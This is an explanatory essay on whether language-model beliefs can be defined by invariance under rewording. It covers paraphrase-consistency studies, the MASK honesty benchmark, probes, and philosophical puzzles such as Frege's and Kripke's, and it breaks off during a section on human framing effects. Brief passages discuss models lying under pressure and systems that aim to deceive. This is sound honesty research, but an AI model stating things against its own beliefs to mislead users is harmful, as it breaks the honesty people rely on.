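# Can a model's beliefs be defined as what stays the same when the wording changes?

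## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Language models are programs that write text by predicting what comes next. People often take their answers to factual questions as a guide to what a model "believes", but the answers can change with the wording. For example, a small model might answer "yes" to "Is a viper a vertebrate?", "Are vipers vertebrates?" and "Do vipers belong to the vertebrates?", but "false" to "True or false: a viper is a vertebrate". The model might believe that vipers are vertebrates and sometimes fail to express it, or it might have no belief on the matter and only react to the words.

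One proposal is that a model believes something only if the relevant state or answer stays the same under every change of wording, language, format or framing that preserves the meaning. A model that answered "yes" to three versions of a question and "false" to a fourth would then have no belief on the matter. Few researchers hold the proposal in this strict form, though many rely on some weaker version when they write that a model believes, knows or lies.

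The viper exchange is invented, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the same thing in 13 real models by giving them sets of reworded questions. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades in 29.7% of the sets, such as correct for one wording and incorrect or not attempted for another. The team switched off random sampling, so chance cannot explain the conflicts. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks of whether two wordings meant the same thing for 92 to 98% of the pairs they judged. The 29.7% figure is still rough, because two different wrong answers get the same grade and so count as agreement, while a right answer and an "I don't know" count as a conflict although they don't contradict each other.

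GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones can look much more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier model families each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and giving a yes-or-no verdict on a moral scenario is a different task from recalling an obscure fact.

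A model's beliefs matter most when we ask whether it is honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone else take it as true. A false statement therefore does not prove a lie, since the model may be mistaken. The same problem affects lie detectors, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, whether behaviour counts as strategic deception depends on what the deceiver believes. Invariance, the property of staying the same under a given set of changes, looks like a way to find the belief without a full theory of what belief is. If a model's reply stays the same when only the wording changes, it seems to depend on what the text says rather than on a surface pattern, some regularity in the text's form.

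### Inside a language model

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of computations, called layers, then revises these lists and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The last step, called the read-out, turns the final activation of the last token into a probability for every possible next token. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025), a good model given the prompt "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

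Researchers can also look at activations directly. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations alone, such as whether the sentence the model has just read is true. They often grade such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on ranking, so even a perfect value does not show that scores stay the same when the wording changes. For example, a probe that gives true sentences 0.9 in one wording and 0.6 in another, and false sentences 0.2 in both, has an AUROC of 1 in each wording.

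In philosophy, a proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, as distinct from its wording, so "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Vipers are vertebrates" express the same proposition. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1.

### The formal statement

Let T be a set of meaning-preserving transformations: changes to a text, such as a paraphrase, a translation, a new format or a new framing, that should leave the proposition the same. Let b be a function that assigns a credence to every text x that makes a claim. It could be the probability that the read-out gives to "true", or the score from a probe. Then b counts as belief only if

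b(t(x)) = b(x) for every text x and every t in T.

Faghih and colleagues had already written nearly the same equation, f(x) = f(T(x)), as an ideal for a reliable system. The proposal turns this engineering ideal into a criterion for having a belief.

If the changes in T can be chained together to turn any sentence into any other that says the same thing, then b has a single value for each proposition, regardless of wording. A smaller T supports only a weaker conclusion. For example, a function that gives the same value to every English paraphrase of a sentence may still give 0.9 to that sentence and 0.4 to its French translation. So the result depends heavily on what belongs in T, and hence on when two sentences say the same thing, which is less obvious than it seems in the viper example.

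The equation alone lets through some absurd candidates. A function that gives 0.7 to every text whatsoever never changes under rewording. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, meet the same trouble with activations and call it "trivial collapse". Their remedy has a within-meaning half and a between-meaning half. Write Φ(x) for the activation that a text produces at some layer. For two paraphrases x₁ and x₂ and a text x₃ with another meaning, they require

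Φ(x₁) ≈ Φ(x₂) and Φ(x₁) ≉ Φ(x₃).

For credences, the requirement that b differ between meanings has to be weaker. Someone can be just as sure that vipers are vertebrates as that Chile is a country, even though these are two different beliefs. So b has to differ only between some propositions.

Exact equality is also too strict for a system that computes with long decimals. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) gives a version with a tolerance, in which a model's next-token probabilities may shift slightly under transformations that preserve logic. For credences, the matching rule is |b(t(x)) − b(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is small. But if each rewording may move the credence by 0.02, a chain of twenty may move it by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, without any single step breaking the rule. Whoever sets ε therefore has to specify whether it limits the change from a single edit or the total change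 across a chain of edits.

Invariance also does not measure how strongly a model believes something. A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.6 under every wording passes the test just as one that always gives it 0.99 does. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the strength of a belief from its stability, but its notion of stability concerns a proposition's place among the model's other beliefs, not its wording.

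Some changes to a text ought to change the credence, and by a predictable amount. Equivariance is the property of changing in such a fixed way when the input changes. Negation is the standard example. If n(x) is the negation of x, then

b(n(x)) = 1 − b(x),

so a model with credence 0.9 in "a viper is a vertebrate" should have 0.1 in "a viper is not a vertebrate". The constant 0.7 fails here. The constant 0.5 passes, which is why the negation rule cannot replace the demand that b differ between propositions.

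A model can pass a paraphrase test without being equivariant. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measured how far a model's credences in "true" and "false" are from adding up to one, and how far its credence moves under paraphrase. The first error, which a test using only paraphrases would miss, was larger in every model tested, with or without evidence in view. When evidence was visible, though, the two credences added up to exactly one in 215 of 288 pairs for a Qwen model and 210 of 288 for a Llama model.

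### Four claims that share one slogan

The claim that belief is what stays the same under rewording can be read in four ways. It may be a definition, in which case believing a proposition is simply being in a state that is stable in this way. It may state a necessary condition, so that no unstable state is a belief, though a belief may require more than stability. It may state a sufficient condition, so that every stable state is a belief. On the weakest reading, stability is only evidence that a state is a belief.

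Let B stand for "the model has the belief" and I for "the model passes the invariance test". Necessity means P(I | B) = 1, sufficiency means P(B | I) = 1, and the evidential claim needs only P(I | B) > P(I | not B). If nine in ten beliefs pass a test and three in ten other states do, a pass triples the odds of belief. If the rewordings are so mild that nearly every state passes, a pass barely changes the odds.

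The definition makes stability across wordings both necessary and sufficient for belief, so one good counterexample to either condition refutes it. A believer who is confused by an odd phrasing would show that stability isn't necessary. It wouldn't be sufficient if some state stayed the same across wordings but recorded, say, what most people think. The claim that stability is evidence of belief can survive both kinds of case, as long as they are exceptions.

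### Answers and internal states

When the wording changes, a model's output can stay the same while its internal state changes, or the reverse. If the read-out gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, the more likely answer flips even though the credence has hardly moved. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, the answer stays the same while the credence shifts by 0.4. Counting matching answers is therefore a coarse way to check whether b(t(x)) = b(x). For this reason, *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests the stability of truth judgments in both the model's representations and its behaviour.

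A model can repeat a sentence word for word, so its activations must carry the wording as well as the meaning, and the whole activation cannot stay the same when the wording changes. Dasgupta and colleagues look for a part of the activation that does. They keep the directions in which a change of meaning moves the activation a lot and a change of wording moves it little, and discard the rest. Because the method selects for stability, that stability must be tested on sentences that were not used in the selection. A deeper limit is that the criterion concerns content, and a model can register what a sentence says without taking it to be true. A state that marks "this text says that vipers are vertebrates" would fully meet the criterion, since it would change with the meaning and stay the same across wordings, but it would be no more a belief than a reader's grasp of a sentence in a novel.

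Philosophers disagree about whether to look for beliefs inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein do so for practical reasons. The usual way to find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q is to offer a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which bet the person takes. A model cannot collect the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care, but researchers can read and edit all its activations, which no one can do with a human brain. Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief* that facts about actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience determine what someone believes, and that deep architecture does not. On that account, a direction in a model's activations that stayed the same when the wording changed, but never affected behaviour or experience, would not be a belief.

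### Who holds which claim

The evidential reading has the longest history. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, defined consistency as a model behaving the same way when its input is reworded without changing the meaning. They found it poor in every model they tried. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, used consistency as one of several signs of belief, measuring it as the share of paraphrase pairs for which a model gives the same output. Their models had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Consistency was 69.5% on one set of questions and 25.8% on a harder set. On the easier set, it was 91.8% when the model had the fact right and 61.4% when it had it wrong.

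Some of that inconsistency may come from the test itself. In one of their pairs, the first question is which team Ali Kanaan plays for and the second is which team he is associated with. For a retired player, the correct answers could differ. Hase and colleagues granted that one might reasonably require higher scores than these before calling something a belief, but they kept the word because "belief-likeness comes in degrees".

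Their use of the word follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that calling an animal's inner state a belief is justified if doing so helps predict what the animal does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts the same standard for models, but warns that their beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test the standard by inferring a hidden belief from a model's outputs and checking how well it predicts them. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. This standard is a rival to invariance because a model can meet it without giving identical answers, as long as one hidden credence predicts how its answers vary with the framing.

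Work on factual reliability often goes further and treats knowledge as something a model can have even when its answers vary, as *Hallucination-R1* and the SimpleQA experiments both do. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies models that answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase. It interprets the failure as a sign that the model may have the fact but not hold it reliably, and it uses inconsistency as a practical signal because nobody can directly settle what a model "truly" knows. Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to even one wording as strong evidence of knowledge, because a lucky guess among thousands of possible answers is unlikely. That argument works poorly for yes-or-no questions, since a model that tossed a fair coin for each of the four viper questions would get at least one right 15 times in 16.

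The MASK benchmark, which measures whether models lie under pressure, comes closest to a working definition. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. In the procedure described in Scale Labs' *MASK*, testers ask a neutral question three separate times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers differ, the model counts as having no stable belief. If they agree and the proposition is yes-or-no, the testers ask two indirect questions, once each. If either reply conflicts with the direct answer, the model again counts as having no belief.

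A model labelled as having no belief cannot be counted as lying, because lying is defined as contradicting a belief. Scale Labs acknowledge that this raises the honesty score of models whose beliefs are unclear. Evasions and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues count as a reason to speak of models as having beliefs.

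Yet the procedure hardly tests rewording. Asking the same question three times leaves the text unchanged, so it detects only the randomness in how a model picks its words, and the indirect questions test what follows from the proposition. Repetition also shows little about whether an answer is stable. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading context, and accuracy fell to 33.8%. Misleading context adds new information, so this was not strictly a failure of invariance, but no one could have predicted the drop from the thirty identical replies. Xu and colleagues prefer to judge belief by how consistent an answer is with the model's answers about related facts.

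### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein include stability under rewording within a broader set of four conditions on an internal representation. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. This includes questions about settled facts about cities, but not about free will or the future of the economy. The rationale is that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well.

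Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be logically consistent or, if they are credences, to follow the rules of probability. It also requires the method for extracting beliefs to work on combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Invariance is part of coherence too, which means that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief that researchers extract.

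Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, for numbers as well as for cities. Use means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output, as a believer draws on a belief. Researchers can check for use by editing activations. If they change the activations that supposedly mark "Paris is in France" as true so that they mark it as false, and the model's answer gets worse, the model was probably relying on that representation.

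They give three reasons for coherence, each of which bears on rephrasing. One is that decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, assign credences to propositions and require those credences to obey the rules of probability.

Another reason concerns measurement. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same state of affairs, so a probe that reads a different belief from each is picking up features of the sentence. The two are equivalent because of what "left" and "right" mean, and no logical rule about "and", "or" and "not" turns one into the other, so T must include more than logical rearrangements. When a reading changes with the phrasing, the fault may therefore lie in the probe rather than the model.

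The remaining reason is that coherence lets an interpreter see the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a model strongly accepted "Seven is larger than two" and rejected "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", nobody could say what it thought. The first sentence implies the second but doesn't paraphrase it, a distinction even careful philosophers can miss. The second is weaker because "or equal to" also allows for equal numbers, so a coherent believer needs only to be at least as confident of it as of the first.

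Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of this is enough. Coherence "on its own is too weak", they write, because many properties besides truth satisfy it, such as being believed by most Westerners. They look to accuracy and use to rule out the other candidates, but use is hard to test without knowing what a model is trying to do. True beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, though the two systems behave quite differently.

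## When do two sentences say the same thing?

Testing a model for invariance requires a list of rewordings that keep the proposition the same. If a rewording on the list changes the proposition, a model can fail the test because it responds to a real difference in meaning. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, counts two texts, from phrases to whole documents, as paraphrases if they mean the same, even when their wording and grammar differ. This is the ordinary idea of a paraphrase, but it leaves open when two meanings are the same.

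### A ladder of rewordings

The changes below run roughly from the safest to the most disputed.

| Change | Example | Same proposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Typography | "Vipers are vertebrates" / "VIPERS ARE VERTEBRATES" | Yes |
| Word order | "It rained yesterday" / "Yesterday it rained" | Yes |
| Active to passive | "Galileo saw the moons" / "The moons were seen by Galileo" | Usually |
| Converse relation | "Anna is taller than Ben" / "Ben is shorter than Anna" | Yes |
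| Synonym | "Jones is a doctor" / "Jones is a physician" | Yes, though reports of belief raise a doubt |
| Translation | "God exists" / "Dieu existe" | Yes, but names and words for species cause trouble |
| Change of units | "It lasted two weeks" / "It lasted fourteen days" | Strictly no, because the match depends on arithmetic |
| Co-referring names | "Cicero was bald" / "Tully was bald" (one man) | Disputed |
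| Logical equivalent | "If it rained, play stopped" / "If play didn't stop, it didn't rain" | Only if propositions are coarse |

Even the safest changes in wording sometimes change the meaning. "Polish furniture" and "polish furniture" differ only by a capital letter but mean different things. "Everyone here speaks two languages" allows each person a different pair, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" suggests that they all share the same pair. In one of Wahle's examples, "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club was a nightclub. So T can't just be a set of rules such as "replace a noun with its synonym", and someone has to check each pair of sentences in context.

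A change of units can change what a sentence says. The logician Alonzo Church took "a fortnight" to be synonymous with "a period of fourteen days" but not with "a period of two weeks". In *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, Church (1954) suggested that people overlook the difference because everyone knows the multiplication table. It becomes obvious when the arithmetic is harder. Someone may know that a marathon is just over 26 miles long and have no idea whether it is just over 42 kilometres. A model that gets the distance right in miles but wrong in kilometres may only have failed at arithmetic.

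A series of small rewordings can also change what a sentence says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Church sets out an argument of his that starts from "Sir Walter Scott is the author of *Waverley*". Scott is also the man who wrote twenty-nine Waverley novels altogether, and swapping in that description gives a sentence that means nearly the same as "The number of Waverley novels that Scott wrote is twenty-nine". Utah has twenty-nine counties, so another swap gives "The number of counties in Utah is twenty-nine". Church wanted to show that sentences stand for truth values rather than propositions, but the argument also matters for T. If T allowed every such step, nobody could believe that Scott wrote *Waverley* without being equally sure about the counties of Utah. T therefore has to exclude swaps between descriptions that merely happen to pick out the same thing, though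 names are a harder case.

### Two names for one planet

Ancient observers called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. Before anyone knew this, a rational person could accept "Hesperus is visible in the evening" and reject "Phosphorus is visible in the evening". The philosopher Gottlob Frege used such cases in 1892 to pose the problem now called Frege's puzzle. If the two names stand for the same planet, the two sentences attribute the same property to the same thing, so how can a rational person accept one and reject the other?

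Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense is a mode of presentation, the way the name presents its object, such as "the bright object in the evening sky". On this view the two sentences express different propositions, and swapping the names doesn't belong in T. A rival view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, holds that a name contributes only the thing it names, so the two sentences express the same proposition and the swap belongs in T. Gray, in *Cognitive Significance*, places the puzzle between a sentence's referential significance, which is how it portrays the world, and its cognitive significance.

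Combined with Mill's view, the invariance criterion has an awkward result. Someone who accepts the Hesperus sentence and rejects the Phosphorus one would have no belief about whether Venus is visible in the evening, even though they look for it every evening and find it.

Frege's view avoids that result, but senses are hard to specify. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) pointed out that most people who know the name "Cicero" can say little more than "a famous Roman orator", and would say the same of "Tully" if they knew that name. Someone who attaches this same description to both names can still wonder whether they belong to one man or two, so the difference in attitude can't always come from a difference in description.

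### Pierre and the two Londons

Saul Kripke's main example involves translation and relies on two principles that people use all the time when they report what others believe. According to the disquotation principle, a normal speaker who thinks about a sentence and sincerely agrees to it believes what it says. According to the translation principle, a correct translation of a true sentence is also true.

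1. Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. He has heard good things about a distant city and sincerely agrees to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre moves to a shabby part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without ever translating. He doesn't realise that the city they call "London" is the one he calls "Londres". He agrees to "London is not pretty" and still stands by everything he used to say in French.
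5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre now seems to have contradictory beliefs, yet he has made no mistake in logic. Even if he were a leading logician, he couldn't find the error by thinking, because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. In a variant of Kripke's, Pierre had said in French only that if New York is pretty, so is London, and in England he decides that London is not pretty. It follows from these two beliefs that New York is not pretty, but Pierre can't draw that conclusion. He thinks the premises are about two different cities, so to him the inference would be a fallacy.

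Kripke considers each way of describing Pierre's beliefs, finds a problem with each, and offers no solution. If Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, he has changed his mind without noticing, even though he still says in French everything he said before. If he doesn't believe that London is not pretty, then an electric shock that wiped out his French and his memories of France would give him that belief, because it would leave him exactly like his neighbours, who do have it. It is absurd that destroying part of his memory would give him a new belief. If he has neither belief, both problems arise. If he has both, a careful thinker is contradicting himself.

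If a criterion for belief requires invariance under translation, Pierre has no belief about whether London is pretty. If his credence is 0.95 in "Londres est jolie" and 0.05 in "London is pretty", then b(t(x)) differs from b(x) by 0.9. Both of Kripke's objections then apply. Pierre had a belief in France and lost it by learning English, without changing his mind about anything. If he forgot his French, he would gain the belief that London is not pretty. The criterion also can't require the same response in every language, because someone who speaks only French has no response to an English sentence and would then believe nothing. It has to cover only the languages a person understands, so whether someone has a belief depends on which languages they have learned.

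This is a direct counterexample to the claim that belief requires stability under translation, unless Pierre believes neither thing. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* takes this view, arguing that nobody has a principled justification for ascribing either belief to him. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* instead treats his words as a rough expression of what he thinks, which may be that the parts of London he has seen in pictures are pretty. A bibliography at The Logic Museum lists more than thirty works on the puzzle published between 1981 and 2013, so a test of belief shouldn't depend on any one solution.

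Leaving proper names out of T would help, but common nouns can cause the same problem. Pierre might learn "lapin" from rabbits in France and "rabbit" from rabbits in England, and think the words refer to two similar species. Kripke thought "médecin" and "doctor" avoided this problem, because a person who had learned both words and thought about it would have to conclude that they apply to the same people.

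Banning translation wouldn't solve the problem either. In another of Kripke's cases, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. They are the same man, but Peter doubts that politicians have musical talent, so he concludes that they are two men with the same name. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when he has the pianist in mind and rejects it when he has the prime minister in mind. So even the mildest possible T, which leaves the text alone and changes only the setting, can change a rational person's answer.

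Kripke also shows that allowing one kind of rewording can mean allowing another. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and English translators render both as "Germany". A sentence that uses "Ashkenaz" may therefore come back with "Germaniah" after it is translated into English and back into Hebrew. So if T allows translation and lets changes follow one another, it also allows some swaps of names, even if its designer didn't intend that.

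Pierre's trouble comes from not knowing that London and Londres are the same city. Models sometimes answer differently in different languages. Before concluding that a model has no belief about London, a tester could ask it whether the two names refer to the same city. If it says yes, ignorance of that fact doesn't explain its different answers.

### Synonyms, sentences and rabbits

In 1950 the philosopher Benson Mates found a problem with plain synonyms, which look safer to swap than names. Church presents it with two sentences about the Roman general Marius. Let D be "The seventh consulate of Marius lasted less than a fortnight", and let D′ be the same sentence with "a period of fourteen days" in place of "a fortnight". Nobody doubts that whoever believes D believes D. But some philosophers doubt that whoever believes D believes D′, if only because they wonder whether synonyms are always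 interchangeable. Swapping the synonyms therefore turns a true sentence about what people doubt into a false one. So it seems that even perfect synonyms can't always replace each other in reports of belief.

Church replied by translating into German, which has no single word for "fortnight". D and D′ become the same German sentence, so it is a contradiction to say in German that Mates doubts one but not the other. The missing word is no more an important gap in German than the lack of a word for a period of fifty-four days and six hours. Church concluded that Mates had mistaken his own doubt, which was really about a claim about words, roughly that whoever fits the English phrase "believes that it lasted less than a fortnight" also fits the phrase with "fourteen days".

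The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that a doubt about the words leads back to a doubt about the thing, since it is a truism that "is an attorney" applies to exactly those who are attorneys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* answers that this truism depends on a fact about English, so someone who doesn't know that fact can't get from one doubt to the other. But it also notes that Church never explained how a person who understands English could have the doubt about the words.

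The argument matters less for T than it may seem, because it concerns beliefs about beliefs, and most tests ask about things like vipers or cities. For simple sentences, Kripke contrasted Pierre with a person who agrees that Jones is a doctor but denies that Jones is a physician. That person either doesn't understand one of the words or can correct the slip by thinking, which Pierre can't do. Synonyms can therefore stay in T, but failing on a synonym doesn't necessarily mean lacking the belief. Someone who thinks that "physician" means a physicist will deny that Jones is a physician but may still be sure that Jones is a doctor.

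Church's translation argument gives one reason to expect beliefs to survive rewording. Church aimed it at Rudolf Carnap, who had analysed a report such as "Columbus believed that the world is round" as, roughly, "Columbus was disposed to agree to the English sentence 'The world is round'". When both are translated into German, the report becomes a German sentence about the shape of the world, while the analysis becomes a German sentence that quotes some English. A German reader who knows no English learns different things from the two, so they don't mean the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the main point doesn't need the translation, because getting from the analysis to the report also requires knowing what "The world is round" means in English, which the analysis doesn't include.

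So believing isn't a relation between a person and a particular sentence. That also fits what people say about animals, since a dog can want to go out without knowing any sentences. This is good support for the idea behind the invariance criterion, but it doesn't establish the criterion itself. Columbus's belief may have no wording of its own, but he might still have reacted differently to two sentences expressing it, as Pierre does.

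The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned whether there is a fact about sameness of meaning. A translator could render "lapin" as "rabbit", as "rabbit stage" (a rabbit at one moment), or as "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine held that with enough adjustments elsewhere, each scheme could fit everything that speakers do. If he was right, a list of meaning-preserving changes can be correct only relative to a scheme of translation. Kripke distinguished this problem from his own puzzle. Quine's difficulty is that too many translations fit, whereas Pierre's case involves only the ordinary translation, and every description it allows seems wrong. Quine's doubt is easier to handle in practice, because testers can adopt the ordinary scheme and say that they have done so.

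### Coarse and fine propositions

Much of this turns on how finely propositions divide. On the coarse view, which Robert Stalnaker and others have defended, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. The proposition that vipers are vertebrates is the set of all worlds in which they are. Write W(x) for the set of worlds in which the sentence x is true. Then x and y say the same thing exactly when

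W(x) = W(y).

This rule defines T clearly without mentioning belief, but it makes T enormous. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so the rule counts them all as one proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* notes that "2 + 2 = 4" then expresses the same proposition as the theorem that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no workable set of axioms proves every truth about whole numbers). Most five-year-olds know that 2 + 2 = 4 but can't even entertain the incompleteness theorem.

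Church had a similar example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, the positive whole numbers n less than 3 are the same as those for which some positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. So "3 is less than 3" and "some positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³" are false in all the same worlds. A child is certain that the first is false and has no opinion on the second. With coarse propositions in T, the child fails the invariance test and so doesn't count as believing that 3 is not less than 3. Stalnaker has tried to answer such problems, but every human being would fail a test of belief that followed his rule for T.

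The fine view builds modes of presentation into propositions. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" then say different things, so T shrinks and the ancient stargazer passes. But T becomes hard to write down, because people attach different information to the same name. Two sentences might present an object in the same way to one person and in different ways to another, so each believer would need a separate T.

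A very coarse T rules out beliefs that people plainly have, but it is unclear how much finer T should be. Suppes (1984), in *A Puzzle About Responses and Congruence of Meaning*, imagines a man called Jones who takes less than 200 milliseconds to agree that Cicero was bald and more than 200 to agree that Tully was. If every difference in response marked a difference in what the sentences say, almost no two sentences would say the same thing. In the extreme case, T contains only the change that leaves everything as it was, and the criterion becomes b(x) = b(x), which rules out nothing because every function satisfies it.

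### "I", "you" and "today"

A sentence can express different claims on different occasions if it contains an indexical, a word such as "I", "you", "here" or "today" whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. If Benny says "I am hungry" and Paula says "I am not hungry", they don't disagree. Someone who says "It is raining today" on Tuesday has to say "It rained yesterday" to make the same claim on Wednesday.

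Kripke leaves indexicals out of the disquotation principle for this reason: a person who agrees to "You are wonderful" need not believe that the reader of Kripke's paper is wonderful. The invariance criterion needs a similar repair. It should apply to a text together with its context, c:

b(x, c) = b(x′, c′) whenever x in c says the same as x′ in c′.

A model may answer "Who is the president now?" differently in two conversations because it was told a different date in each. It has then answered two different questions, so it would be a mistake to count the difference as instability.

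Replacing every indexical with a name or a date to avoid the problem can change how a thinker understands the sentence. In an example from the philosopher Mark Richard, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally is talking to Bill on the phone when she sees a steamroller heading for an occupied phone booth. She doesn't know that the man in the booth is Bill. She accepts "He is in danger" while pointing out of the window, but denies "You are in danger" while speaking into the phone. Both sentences are about Bill, and she waves only because she accepts the first. If a tester rewrote both as "Bill is in danger", the difference that explains her behaviour would disappear.

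### Is the criterion circular?

Frege's puzzle suggests a natural test for sameness of meaning. Two sentences differ in meaning if a rational person could believe one without believing the other. Using this test to choose the rewordings in T would make the criterion circular. A state would count as a belief if it stayed the same under those rewordings, but we would already need to know what believing is to choose them.

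The circularity would also protect the criterion from counterevidence. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a viper is a vertebrate, but "false" when asked whether the statement "A viper is a vertebrate" is true or false. Someone who wanted to credit the model with the belief could always reply that the two prompts present the matter in different ways and so were never in T.

Others have run into the same difficulty. Donald Davidson took "Galileo said that the earth moves" to mean that one of Galileo's utterances "samesays" the speaker's own words, and other philosophers extended the idea to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these philosophers must then explain when an utterance and a belief samesay each other without assuming that the two share a content. Kripke thinks Frege's senses have the same problem. If two names share a sense when speakers link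 them to the same properties, we still have to decide whether the words for those properties mean the same, and Pierre could think "England" and "Angleterre" name two different countries.

One could try to break the circle by using people's beliefs to fix T and then testing models against it. This avoids strict circularity, but it takes human belief for granted and so can't define belief in general. People's answers also change with how a question is framed, which makes them an uncertain standard.

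The best reply is to fix T before the test, using a rule that doesn't mention the beliefs of whoever is tested. Church did this for formal languages by including the rules of synonymy in the description of the language. He admitted that for English he had to settle the meaning of "fortnight" more or less arbitrarily, because dictionaries didn't cover the point or gave conflicting definitions. Researchers who test models usually rely on human judges, as Faghih and colleagues did when they asked annotators whether two questions meant the same thing.

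However, judges use their own knowledge, so someone who knows that Cicero was Tully may well accept a pair of sentences that differ only in the name. Matching truth conditions alone would admit too many pairs, as the child and Fermat's theorem show. A better rule combines the two tests and admits a pair only if the sentences are true in the same circumstances and a competent speaker can see this from the words, without further facts or calculation. This rule keeps converse relations and plain synonyms, and it excludes Cicero and Tully, miles and kilometres, and Fermat's theorem.

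A criterion with a fixed list of rewordings T is no longer circular, but it is relative to T and doesn't specify which T is right for belief. Pierre's answers are stable across every French rewording and across every English one. By the French list he believes that London is pretty, by the English list he believes that it isn't, and by the two lists together he believes neither. This is no great problem if stability is only evidence of belief, since different tests can give different evidence about the same person. It is much worse for a definition, because what Pierre believes about London shouldn't depend on which list a tester uses.

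## Do people's own beliefs pass the test?

People are the clearest examples of believers, so a definition that implies they lack many of their ordinary beliefs must be wrong. Kripke's Pierre fails the invariance test, but few people are in his position. However, psychologists have found similar instability in people who have all the relevant facts, when only the wording changes.

### The disease problem

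The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths.

| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
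|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will (78%) |

The options are the same in both versions, since if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. Yet 72% of the students chose the certain option in the first version and 22% in the second. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. The effect is easy to reproduce. *Online panels in social science research* reports that among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 73.7% chose the certain option in the first version and 41.0% in the second.

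The gap is smaller when the same people read both versions. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 71% chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths. About 20% changed their choice in line with the framing. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, so they may come from unusually careful readers.

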